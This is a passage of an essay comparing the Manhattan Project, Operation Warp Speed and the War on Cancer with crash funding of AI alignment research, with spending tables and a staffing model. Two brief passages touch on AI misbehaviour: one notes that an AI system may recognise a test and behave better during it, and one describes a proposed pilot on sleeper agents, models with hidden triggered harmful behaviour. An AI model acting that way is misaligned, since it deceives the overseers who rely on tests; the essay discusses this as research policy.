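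Roosevelt approved the effort in January 1942, six weeks after the United States entered the war. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August and in September gave command to Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction. Within two days Groves had moved to buy a site in Tennessee, a purchase his predecessor had put off, and had obtained a higher priority for materials. On 1 December he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium plants. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction a day later. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants under a plan that itemised $500 million.

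The Army built its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and its plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, opened in New Mexico in spring 1943. *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, gives the project's monthly spending, and a reader posted those figures below Wellerstein's article.

| Month | Spending that month | Stage of the work |
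|---|---|---|
| January 1943 | $2.0 million | Preparing the Oak Ridge site |
| August 1943 | $41.3 million | Construction at Oak Ridge, first reactor works at Hanford |
| February 1944 | $61.3 million | First small batches of enriched uranium |
| August 1944 | $111.4 million | Highest month, two months after employment peaked |
| July 1945 | $47.2 million | First test explosion |

The Manhattan Project's monthly spending rose 55-fold in nineteen months, after more than three years of small-scale research had shown that a bomb was probably possible.

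Planners badly underestimated how much the project would grow. They designed Oak Ridge for 13,000 residents, but 75,000 people lived there in September 1945. The Army accepted such an inaccessible site for Los Alamos partly because it expected the laboratory to stay small, according to the laboratory's official account, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961).

### What the money bought

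The usual figure of $2 billion for the project's cost is about right, though the total depends on the closing date. The monthly figures add up to about $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion to the end of 1945. Gosling seems to use the 1946 total in saying that Groves had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The National Park Service puts the cost at more than $30 billion in 2023 dollars.

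Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) uses the same accounts as Brookings and divides them by site.

| Item | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million | 27% |
| Oak Ridge, electromagnetic plant | $478 million | 25% |
| Oak Ridge, everything else | $199 million | 11% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
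| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Special materials, heavy water and overhead | $167 million | 9% |

Los Alamos and the other research together cost about $144 million, less than 8% of the project's total. The plants' budgets must have paid for some research too, because engineers were still solving basic problems as they built. Even so, the project is much stronger evidence that a government can spend money very quickly on construction than that it can do so on research.

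The peak of about 125,000 workers is also roughly correct. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, an online copy of Gosling's history, gives a slightly higher figure of approximately 130,000, perhaps because Wellerstein's figure leaves out soldiers and government staff.

Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, nearly four for each job at its peak. The estimate is rough because he assumed that contractors replaced 17% of their workers every month. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month, and three people resigned for each one dismissed. The most common reason for resigning was illness, followed by moving elsewhere. Turnover among Oak Ridge plant operators was lower, at 6.6%.

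A building site can tolerate turnover of 20% a month because a replacement carpenter is useful almost immediately. If a research group lost people at that rate, only about 7% of its recruits would complete a year of training.

### How the project absorbed so much

When theorists met in Berkeley in June 1942, they already had enough data to leave no large gaps in their picture of how a bomb would work, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* similarly describes the theory as understood in outline before the laboratory opened. The amount of material needed was much less certain. In autumn 1942 theorists doubled their estimate for each bomb, and in July 1943 Los Alamos warned that it would need three times as much as earlier estimates had indicated. Groves responded by doubling the size of the electromagnetic plant, building more of something the project had already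 designed.

**Most jobs needed little training.** Contractors hired and trained almost 5,000 people to operate and maintain the electromagnetic plant in the second half of 1943. Many of the control panel operators were women who had graduated from local high schools. Skilled construction workers were harder to find, and some tasks required special security clearances.

Groves hired firms whose managers were already used to working together. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant, the Tennessee Eastman Corporation ran it, and Union Carbide worked on gaseous diffusion. DuPont took on the plutonium plants for its costs plus one dollar, although it had told Groves that the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low. By hiring whole firms, Groves largely avoided the limit on growth that Penrose described, which arises because existing managers have to train new ones.

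The Chicago scientists who had invented the reactor resented DuPont's control and complained that their laboratory was becoming its subsidiary. But DuPont's caution later prevented a long delay. The first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944 and shut down on its own within two days because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons for the chain reaction to continue. DuPont's engineers had included many extra fuel tubes over the objections of some scientists, and filling them allowed the reactor to overcome the xenon.

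**The project had priority for scarce goods.** Copper was so short that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the electromagnetic plant's magnets. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, a popular account, estimates that in 1943 the project took more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel. It also estimates that Oak Ridge used about 1% of national electricity. Gosling gives one-seventh at the end of the war, which is probably much too high. Despite this priority, shortages of electronic tubes, generators and other equipment threatened the electromagnetic plant's schedule.

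**Los Alamos recruited established scientists.** Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to persuade physicists to join. Many were already working on parts of the bomb project, since at least nine universities and institutes had subcontracts for it by then. Some groups brought their equipment, including a cyclotron and two other kinds of particle accelerator. Oppenheimer also had to take people from other war research. Robert Bacher left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory on condition that he could resign if the Army put the scientists under military command. The Army had planned to do so but never did.

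Groves accepted waste to save time. He told the Chicago laboratory that a wrong decision was better than none, and that it should pursue several designs if none stood out, because time was worth more than money. He also skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build to test a new process. As a result, the operators of the electromagnetic plant discovered its faults in the full-size machines. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the first set of magnets, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. The first four sets did not all run together until April 1944, four months late. Skipping the pilot plants may still have saved time overall, but nobody can say how much.

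### Parallel routes to a bomb

In May 1942 the scientific committee overseeing the work compared four ways of making bomb material. Three of them separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium:

- A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards.
- Gaseous diffusion pushes the gas through thousands of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily.
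- The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.

The fourth method was to make plutonium in a reactor. The committee found no method clearly ahead of the others. Money was available, and the members thought the outcome of the war might depend on their choice, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production.

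This turned out to be fortunate, because the experts' favourites kept changing.

| Method | Early opinion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Many scientists' first choice in 1940 | Groves's committee cancelled it in November 1942 because the test machines kept failing |
| Gaseous diffusion | First choice of the British in 1941 and of an American review in late 1942 | Late, and useful in 1945 mainly for partly enriched uranium |
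| Electromagnetic | The British dismissed it in 1941, but the Americans nearly chose it alone in 1942 | Produced the weapon-grade uranium |
| Plutonium | The British dismissed it in 1941, and DuPont thought success unlikely | Supplied the first test bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | The uranium committee rejected it in 1940 | The Navy kept it going, and it supplied slightly enriched uranium in 1945 |

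In autumn 1942, the electromagnetic method came closer than any other to receiving all the money, but James Conant, a chemist and president of Harvard, persuaded the committee not to fund it alone. If the committee had then put everything into gaseous diffusion, the next favourite, it would have spent 1944 waiting for a good enough barrier, which nobody could yet make.

The separation methods relied on different physical principles, so a fault in one did not mean that the others would fail. Scherer's parallel approaches save the most time when this is true. Groves had begun with competing methods, but they became more useful in combination. By early 1945 the thermal and gaseous diffusion plants were each enriching uranium slightly, and the electromagnetic plant was turning their product into bomb material.

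Philip Abelson had developed thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one, and continued his work at a Navy laboratory. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project, and Groves was not up to date on Abelson's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Abelson had 100 columns, and Groves then gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142. The project could expand this neglected method only because another funder, the Navy, had kept a small team working on it.

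### The summer of 1944

Los Alamos considered two bomb designs. In the gun design, an artillery barrel fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, so that together they exceed the critical mass. In the implosion design, explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it evenly until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. The laboratory planned to use the gun design for both uranium and plutonium because, unlike implosion, it relied on familiar technology.

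Small samples of plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge began to reach Los Alamos in spring 1944. Tests on them confirmed a warning from Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium, that some plutonium atoms left in a reactor would absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits on its own and emits neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, those neutrons would start the reaction while the two pieces of plutonium were still approaching each other, and the pieces would melt before they met. Chemists could not remove the plutonium-240 because it is chemically the same as the rest of the plutonium.

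On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. Implosion was now the only way to use plutonium, and it looked unlikely to succeed. Without it, the Hanford plants would have contributed nothing to the war. Moving the laboratory's effort to implosion was an unusual case of concentration, because the evidence had ruled out the gun without showing that implosion would work.

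Oppenheimer ordered a reorganisation the same month. Two new divisions, G (for "gadget", the bomb's code name) and X (for explosives), took over most of the implosion work.

| Person | Work before July 1944 | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bacher | Head of experimental physics | Head of G Division, which ran implosion experiments and designed the bomb |
| George Kistiakowsky | Deputy to William Parsons, working on implosion | Head of X Division, which made the explosive parts |
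| William Parsons | Head of ordnance, including the guns | Overall construction and delivery of the bombs |
| Hans Bethe | Head of theory | Head of theory |

The new divisions were in place by August. According to *Weapon Physics Division*, a chapter of the official Los Alamos history, G Division's orders were to experiment with critical masses, invent ways to observe an implosion and use them to learn how implosions behave. The leaders had chosen a single approach, but they again pursued several options within it. G Division tried five main methods of observation, including X-rays and a radioactive source from Oak Ridge.

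The official history divides its story at August 1944 but denies that there was a major break in the laboratory's work. *Mission Change in the Large Laboratory* (Hoddeson 1992), a study of the implosion programme by the Los Alamos historian Lillian Hoddeson, emphasises the change more. The two views are compatible. The laboratory reorganised quickly, partly because implosion already had people, equipment and a list of known problems.

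Seth Neddermeyer had been testing implosions since 1943. OSTI's *Implosion Necessity* describes him as working in relative obscurity because Parsons gave the gun priority. His tests showed that the hard part was squeezing the material evenly, which he could not do at the low speeds he had achieved. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested much faster compression, which he argued would be more even, need less plutonium and tolerate impurities better. Oppenheimer then gave Kistiakowsky the job of perfecting the technique. By March 1944 Parsons's group had a model of an implosion bomb and was testing it with B-29 bombers. When evidence against the gun emerged, the implosion program already had a leader, a theory and a rough design for the weapon's shape.

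Finding enough staff took much longer than reassigning division heads, which took weeks. In autumn 1944 Conant sent Los Alamos as many scientists as Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare. Chicago could spare some because it had finished much of its reactor design work. Conant also hired every civilian machinist he could find and arranged for soldiers with technical skills to work at Los Alamos. A rocket research team at the California Institute of Technology helped to buy supplies, test fuses and develop components, but physicists remained scarce.

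The best staffing figures are for the chemists and metallurgists, who had to turn plutonium into metal of the right shape. *Chemistry and Metallurgy*, another chapter of the laboratory's history, reports that their division grew from about 20 people in June 1943 to about 400 at its peak in 1945. About 20 arrived between December 1943 and April 1944 from other laboratories that had been working on the same problem, and four more came from California when an unrelated project there ended.

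Many of the most suitable people worked elsewhere in the Manhattan Project, and nobody had the authority to decide which laboratory should have them. The chapter calls the resulting difficulties "almost insurmountable". The shortage of metallurgists was especially serious because no other site could do the metalwork for the weapon experiments. The project had ample money and the president's support, but it could not easily move a few dozen specialists between its own laboratories.

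The change of plan also made earlier work less useful, because implosion did not need the extremely pure plutonium that the division had spent months learning to produce for the gun.

Los Alamos received its first plutonium from Hanford on 2 February 1945 and approved an implosion design in March. Oppenheimer then appointed three senior scientists, whom he called the Cowpuncher Committee, to "ride herd" on the work. The implosion test succeeded on 16 July, one day short of a year after the plutonium gun's cancellation. Groves had hoped for implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945.

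Oppenheimer concentrated most of the laboratory's effort on implosion but also supported a fallback and a more speculative project. Parsons's group finished the uranium gun, and tests in late 1944 removed most doubts about it, so the project would probably have had a bomb even if implosion had failed. Edward Teller kept a small group working on the hydrogen bomb, which could not have helped in the war.

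### Doubts about the project as a model

In his history, Gosling credits the Manhattan Project with providing the organisational model for later American "big science". But historians of the project have reasons to doubt how far it can guide any other research, and whether its conditions could hold for alignment research is a separate question.

Los Alamos took much longer to develop the hydrogen bomb than the atomic bomb. Theorists discussed a hydrogen bomb at Berkeley in June 1942, but the laboratory did not test one until November 1952. The physics was harder and the basic science less settled, far fewer people worked on it, and for years nobody set a deadline. Most of the wartime scientists had also gone back to their universities.

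Groves ran the project as an engineering effort. He told scientists to avoid research with no direct use for the bomb, which makes sense when everyone knows what they are building. In a field that is still looking for the right question, the same order might keep researchers from finding it.

Secrecy also let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, a freedom few research managers have. He had money as long as the White House backed him, but that support became uncertain when the war ended. The project lost more than 10,000 workers in September 1945, and its monthly spending fell from $58.8 million in October to $23.9 million in November.

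People also remember the Manhattan Project because it worked. Germany and Japan had atomic research programmes during the war, and neither came close to a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with an estimated 600,000 people, but it had information from a spy at Los Alamos and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. The American project also relied on some luck, since the plutonium route might have failed at Hanford without DuPont's extra fuel tubes. Its original aim was to have a bomb before Germany did, but Germany surrendered two months before the first American test.

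David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume of the Los Alamos history in 1946, admitted that an official record had to leave out many personal factors. He believed the laboratory's success depended on accumulated experience and skill in dealing with both people and technical problems, and that these were inseparable from the personalities involved. Another organisation could copy the project's divisions and committees without acquiring that experience.

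## Operation Warp Speed and the conditions for rapid growth

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a crash programme to develop, manufacture and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. By March 2021 it had committed at least $20 billion, roughly two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's total cost, adjusted for inflation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus.

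### What the programme bought

The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the programme together. Moncef Slaoui, a drug industry veteran, became its chief adviser. According to a profile that 1619 Education reposted, he first asked officials whether anyone would interfere and whether the programme was "empowered 100%", and they gave him the assurances he needed.

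The US Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports about $13 billion committed by the end of 2020, and its *COVID-19* (2021) reports at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. Awards from March to June 2020 mostly paid for development, including human trials, while later awards mostly paid for manufacturing or finished doses.

Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, a Defense Department official, explained the strategy in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020). The program chose four platforms, which are general methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new disease, and planned to back eight candidates in parallel, two on each platform. A candidate needed good early data, a realistic chance of starting a large trial between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could produce more than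 100 million doses by mid-2021.

The government announced support for six vaccine candidates on three platforms, all designed to make the immune system recognise the coronavirus's spike protein. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that the body's cells use to make the protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a virus that cannot reproduce. Protein vaccines contain the spike protein itself. GAO classified the mRNA and vector platforms as not yet used in any licensed vaccine, while protein vaccines already protected people against hepatitis B.

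| Company | Type | First production award, for 100 million doses | Position on 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | Large-trial results, no application yet |
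| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Large-trial results from Britain only |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Large trial not yet started |

These orders came to 600 million doses, twice the programme's target of 300 million, because officials expected some candidates to fail. General Gustave Perna, who led the operation with Slaoui, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that the operation also backed a variety of vaccines because different ones might suit different groups, such as children and older adults.

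The contracts shared the risk in different ways. Pfizer received $19.50 a dose only after the FDA authorised its vaccine and the doses arrived. Moderna received $12.25 a dose in instalments as it met milestones, starting before authorisation, plus a $3 bonus per dose for winning authorisation by the end of January 2021. The government could end either agreement if the vaccine failed.

Five of the six companies were making doses on a commercial scale by January 2021, although the FDA had authorised only two vaccines. Early manufacture makes sense when the likely gain from speed exceeds the likely waste. Let *p* be the chance that a vaccine works, *C* the cost of the early doses, *m* the months saved and *V* the value of having the vaccine a month sooner. Early manufacture pays if:

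p · m · V > (1 − p) · C

Suppose a vaccine has an even chance of working, its first doses cost $1.2 billion, and making them early saves three months. Making them early is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than $400 million. Congress had already voted more than $2 trillion in emergency aid, so the programme could afford to discard many doses.

The companies also overlapped their trials. Developers normally test a vaccine for safety on fewer than 100 people, then on a few hundred, and then on thousands to measure protection. One company told GAO that it might usually spend six months studying its second-stage results before starting the third stage, but that this time it spent three weeks. Every company that had begun a third-stage trial by January 2021 had done so before finishing its first-stage trial.

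Slaoui said his team had separated the steps it could speed up from those it shouldn't (Simunaci, *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*). All six companies still tested their vaccines on small groups first. Moderna's large trial enrolled about 30,000 people and Pfizer's about 44,000.

### Why the money could be used so quickly

Scientists had done much of the necessary research before Covid-19 appeared. By 2017, several American laboratories studying the related virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome had found how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Moderna and Pfizer both used that design in their vaccines. The Defense Department's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA platform, about a fiftieth of what the government later paid for the company's first 100 million doses.

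*Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* (Lurie, Saville and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar advantage in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Developers produced a vaccine fairly quickly because influenza vaccines were a mature technology and regulators had already made key decisions about them. In 2020, all six companies told GAO that earlier experience with their platforms had helped with steps they would normally repeat for each new vaccine. One had more than ten previous animal safety studies to draw on. Janssen had already made an Ebola vaccine with the same vector.

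The programme could also hire organisations that already did this kind of work. Pfizer made its American doses in its own plants and took no development money from the programme. The other five companies used contract manufacturers. Ledgerwood (2020), of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that research networks the institutes already funded were running the large trials. Most of the new money went to firms that already employed people trained in vaccine science, so nobody had to train tens of thousands more.

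Everyone also knew how to recognise success. Efficacy is the percentage by which vaccination cuts the rate of disease:

efficacy = 1 − (rate among vaccinated people / rate among people given a placebo)

The FDA wanted an efficacy of at least 50%, according to *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022), and an independent board checked the data at points fixed in advance. In Pfizer's main analysis, there were 8 cases of Covid-19 in the vaccinated group and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, an efficacy of 95%. Moderna's result was almost the same. Purchasing officials could use these results to decide which contracts to extend without understanding mRNA.

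### Where the programme ran into limits

Deliveries fell well short of the early promises. At the launch, Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged about ten times too high. In June 2020, HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gave the goal as 300 million doses by January 2021. An undated version of the fact sheet promises only the first doses by then, and in August Slaoui and Hepburn wrote of delivering 300 million in the first half of 2021. The sceptics were also wrong. They had pointed out that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever taken less than four years.

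By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the original goal of 300 million. Releases averaged 8 million doses a week until mid-February and rose to 24 million a week by March. Companies had released 226 million doses by 29 March, and at that pace would have reached the goal in late April, about three months late.

Money could not immediately buy more manufacturing capacity. Before the pandemic, most of the world's vaccine plants were already making other products, and few factories had room for the last step, filling sterile vials. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had previously arrived within a week. Some plants struggled to hire middle and senior managers. The Defense Department lent 16 staff to check quality at two sites, and some were still at one of them in March 2021.

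The government used the Defense Production Act, which lets federal agencies move their contracts to the front of a supplier's queue. By December 2020 it had given priority to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. Most of the companies said this helped, but Janssen warned that it could leave makers of other life-saving medicines short. Officials confirmed that the priority orders were beginning to crowd out other products, including the seasonal flu vaccine, though HHS thought worldwide demand was the main cause of the shortages.

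The people giving the injections also had too little preparation. Before vaccination began, the government had made about $340 million available to states and other local authorities to prepare, compared with $13 billion for the whole programme. The last $140 million was due the day after the first injections. Health officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive or when. They also had to plan the campaign while managing the rest of their pandemic response.

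The worst failure happened at a Baltimore plant owned by the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions. The main account is *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), by Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. FDA inspectors reported in April 2020 that the plant did not train employees for their tasks or do enough to prevent contamination. The government still gave Emergent a $628 million contract in May.

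Emergent itself reported that summer that most of its temporary staff had little or no drug-industry experience. Bacteria and other microbes spoiled batches in the autumn. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of its own vaccine, because staff had not decontaminated or disposed of waste properly. The government stopped production the next month. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, told the investigators "shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's manufacturing experience would be enough.

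In May 2022 the investigators put the loss at nearly 400 million doses, counting the main ingredient for that many doses, most of it not yet in vials (Bruggeman and Pezenik, 2022, *Emergent BioSolutions discarded ingredients for 400 million COVID-19 vaccines, probe finds*). The subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the total to 525 million. All the vaccine that Emergent made after restarting production in August 2021 was unusable, so even a pause to correct the faults had not worked. The investigators belonged to one party and were criticising the other's administration, but they relied largely on company documents, and regulators in the European Union, Canada and South Africa also found that the plant did not meet their standards.

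Diversification only partly protected the programme from this failure. Janssen and AstraZeneca had separate vaccines, but in early 2021 Emergent was the only active American source of the main ingredient for both. A fault in one building therefore held up two of the six candidates, while Pfizer and Moderna supplied most of the country's doses from other plants. Alignment agendas can also share a weakness if they depend on the same few supervisors, the same source of compute or one company's model.

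### Six conditions compared

Operation Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project shared several conditions. The table compares these with the conditions facing an alignment agenda that has just become the favourite and has no government backing.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Operation Warp Speed | Alignment agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled underlying science | Largely | Largely | Doubtful |
| Share of work that is building or production | More than 90% of the cost | About two-thirds of early awards | Small, unless compute or AI agents do most of the work |
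| Existing organisations to hire | Large industrial firms | Drug companies and trial networks | AI companies, universities and small non-profits |
| Legal priority over scarce inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear test of success | A nuclear explosion | Fewer cases of disease | For some known flaws |
| Tolerance of waste | Very high | Very high for doses, low for safety | High for money, low for supervisors' time |

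The two-thirds figure for vaccines is the total of the six production awards, $8.75 billion, divided by the $12.8 billion that the government had awarded by November 2020. Some of the production awards may also have paid for trials, so production's true share could be lower.

Neither the Manhattan Project nor Operation Warp Speed began with finished science. The physicists were very unsure how much uranium a bomb needed, and no licensed vaccine had used mRNA. But the physicists and vaccine designers already understood the mechanism they relied on, and mostly needed to measure quantities and make the process work at scale. Even an alignment agenda with good evidence behind it may be less mature than those programmes were at the start, because a method that works on today's models may still fail on stronger ones. This is probably the most important difference, since every other condition is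 easier to meet once people know what they are trying to build.

Vaccine production absorbs money easily because making more doses takes no new ideas. Some alignment work is similar. Engineers can build secure computer clusters and realistic test environments, and an agenda with automatic scoring can run thousands of AI agents on its problems. A company with a reliable alignment method would also have to apply it to each new model, which is closer to manufacturing than to research. Unlike vaccine doses, though, experiments are useful only after an experienced researcher has interpreted the results.

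The large AI companies have engineers, managers and computer clusters, and a government or a rich foundation could pay them by milestone, as the Defense Department paid Moderna. They also have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions. But their alignment teams compete for compute with the products that earn the company's income, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did. Pfizer and Moderna didn't face this conflict, because they wanted to sell the same vaccines that the government wanted to buy. Non-profits don't face it either, but most are too small to take on hundreds of people.

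An agenda could not easily recover from losing its main organisation. Five of the vaccine contracts allowed the government to have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the company stopped production. Officials doubted this would be practical, because the new manufacturer would need the expertise and facilities to use the recipe. A research group's methods depend even more on the people who know them.

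Private funders are weakest on legal priority. A foundation can offer a higher price for chips but cannot make a supplier serve it first. A government probably could, and it could also press AI companies to let outside researchers study their models, which would help some agendas more than money would. But a priority order cannot create experienced researchers, and even the wartime Army struggled to move a few dozen metallurgists between its own laboratories. Giving one agenda priority would also take compute from others, including those a funder keeps as a fallback, much as the vaccine contracts made it harder for makers of other medicines to get supplies.

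The vaccine trials followed people for a median of about two months and left out pregnant women and most children, so their headline figures gave an incomplete picture. The FDA accepted this for emergency use because it judged that the likely benefits outweighed the risks. Alignment researchers could similarly agree on a standard that is good enough for a limited release, and they already have scores for flaws such as sycophancy. But an AI system, unlike a virus, may recognise a test and behave better during it. A vaccine's rare side effects also appear a few at a time, which gives doctors a chance to respond, whereas a single failure in a very capable model could be much harder to contain.

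Funders with large fortunes and short deadlines could tolerate a lot of waste. If ten teams cost $5 million each and nine fail, the $45 million lost is about the price of 3.7 million of Moderna's first doses. But each failed team also takes time from its advisers and reviewers, which the funder cannot buy back. Bad work can also do harm. Inspections and laboratory tests caught Emergent's contaminated batches before anyone used them, but an alignment field that had grown tenfold in a year might have nobody free to catch a mistaken claim that a model is safe.

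### Proposals for a crash programme on AI safety

Several people have used these precedents to argue for a government programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* accepts that such comparisons are a cliché of American politics, but says AI is an exception because the short time before human-level systems "puts a huge premium on acting with speed and decisiveness". The proposed project would, among other things, bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols.

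The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a $250 million pilot on sleeper agents, AI models with hidden harmful behaviour that someone could trigger later. Teams would test leading AI companies for this risk and identify missing defences. If the pilot went well, the government would expand it into a national security initiative lasting several years and costing billions of dollars. The institute separately proposes a national "sprint" to protect AI systems from theft and sabotage through better hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that scaling up the science of how models work requires federal money because AI companies pursue "disjointed research agendas".

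The strongest argument for a crash programme holds even if alignment does not closely resemble vaccine development. If transformative AI is a few years away, a programme with a modest chance of success may be worth many billions of dollars, by the same reasoning that justified making vaccines before trial results. A government can also remove obstacles that money alone cannot, such as companies' refusal to share models or their fear of losing ground by slowing down. The programme could start immediately on the work that is already engineering. The security sprint fits this argument best, because it aims for a defined level of protection and existing contractors know how to build much of what it needs.

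However, both programmes expanded work that small groups had already shown to be promising. Their leaders could fund several approaches at full scale because each had a plausible mechanism and a test that would expose failure. An alignment programme launched before researchers had such a mechanism and test would probably attract people faster than anyone could supervise them, fill the field with existing projects relabelled as alignment, and take up the time of the experts most likely to find the missing idea. The sleeper-agent proposal partly addresses this by starting with a pilot. But the pilot's $250 million budget is about 70% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, so the pilot would strain this small field if it hired mostly from within it.

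A government programme might also change its purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" human-level AI. Officials who fear falling behind a rival country may be more willing to pay for that than for safety research. If they ran both from one budget, alignment researchers could have to compete for compute with the systems they were supposed to make safe.

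The objection seems stronger than the case for a crash programme when an agenda's main questions are still open. It becomes much weaker once a method has a convincing explanation and a test that is hard to game. Until then, crash funding is best spent on security, shared tools and access to models, which would help whichever agenda ends up leading.

### Famous successes and the War on Cancer

The two programmes are poor evidence of how often crash programmes work, because people study them mainly for having succeeded. Suppose ten programmes have money, urgency and political backing, and two succeed. Someone who studies only those two may conclude that the three conditions are enough, although the eight failures had them as well. Finding out why the two succeeded requires studying the failures too.

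The War on Cancer is a useful comparison. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure, and urged the country to make the kind of effort that had split the atom and put people on the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $815 million in 1977, more than doubling after inflation. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

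The programme did not find a cure, and the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until about 1991. Smoking caused much of that rise, so the death rate is an unfair measure of the research. Cancer is also many diseases, and the budget grew over six years instead of one or two. But the programme had money, presidential support, established universities and hospitals to fund, and a measurable goal. Unlike the vaccine developers of 2020, its researchers did not have a good understanding of the mechanism they were trying to stop.

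The money did produce useful research. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that healthy cells carry a gene closely related to one that a cancer-causing virus uses. Discoveries like this later led to drugs that target particular mutations, but most of those drugs didn't reach patients until the late 1990s or later.

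## Preparing capacity before the evidence arrives

Both crash programmes drew on people, firms and research that existed before the programmes became priorities. A funder who expects to eventually concentrate on one alignment agenda could pay for some similar capacity before knowing which agenda the evidence will favour. The value of this preparation depends on how much more research it would let the chosen agenda produce before the funder's deadline.

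### A three-year estimate

The agenda in the opening example has fifty people, ten of them supervisors, and its budget has just risen from $20 million to $200 million a year. The following assumptions are illustrative, and most come from the earlier formulas:

- The agenda's own staff become supervisors at the 24% a year of the supervisor growth model, which takes it from 10 supervisors to 21 in three years. New money can't change this within three years.
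- Each supervisor takes on three newcomers at the start of every year.
- A newcomer produces nothing for twelve months and uses 30% of a colleague's time, then works as well as anyone else. Three newcomers therefore take up nearly all of a supervisor's research time.
- One person in twenty leaves each year, and each person costs $400,000 a year including compute, as before the increase.
- λ is 0.5, so four times as many effective researchers produce twice as much.

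If *N* is the number of established staff and *n* the number of newcomers, output compared with the old agenda is:

output = ((N − 0.3·n) / 50)^0.5

The table compares three ways of growing. With inside training, all newcomers are trainees. With outside recruits, ten of each year's newcomers are experienced researchers from other fields who can supervise after a year. With early preparation, the funder also hired twenty such researchers and seven extra managers in the two years before the evidence arrived, and all twenty researchers can supervise on the agenda from the first day.

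| | Inside training | Outside recruits | Early preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount after one year | 78 | 78 | 157 |
| Headcount after two years | 112 | 140 | 272 |
| Headcount after three years | 155 | 237 | 417 |
| Supervisors after three years | 21 | 48 | 65 |
| Output in the first year | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Output in the second year | 1.12 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| Output in the third year | 1.35 | 1.43 | 2.06 |
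| Total output over three years | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

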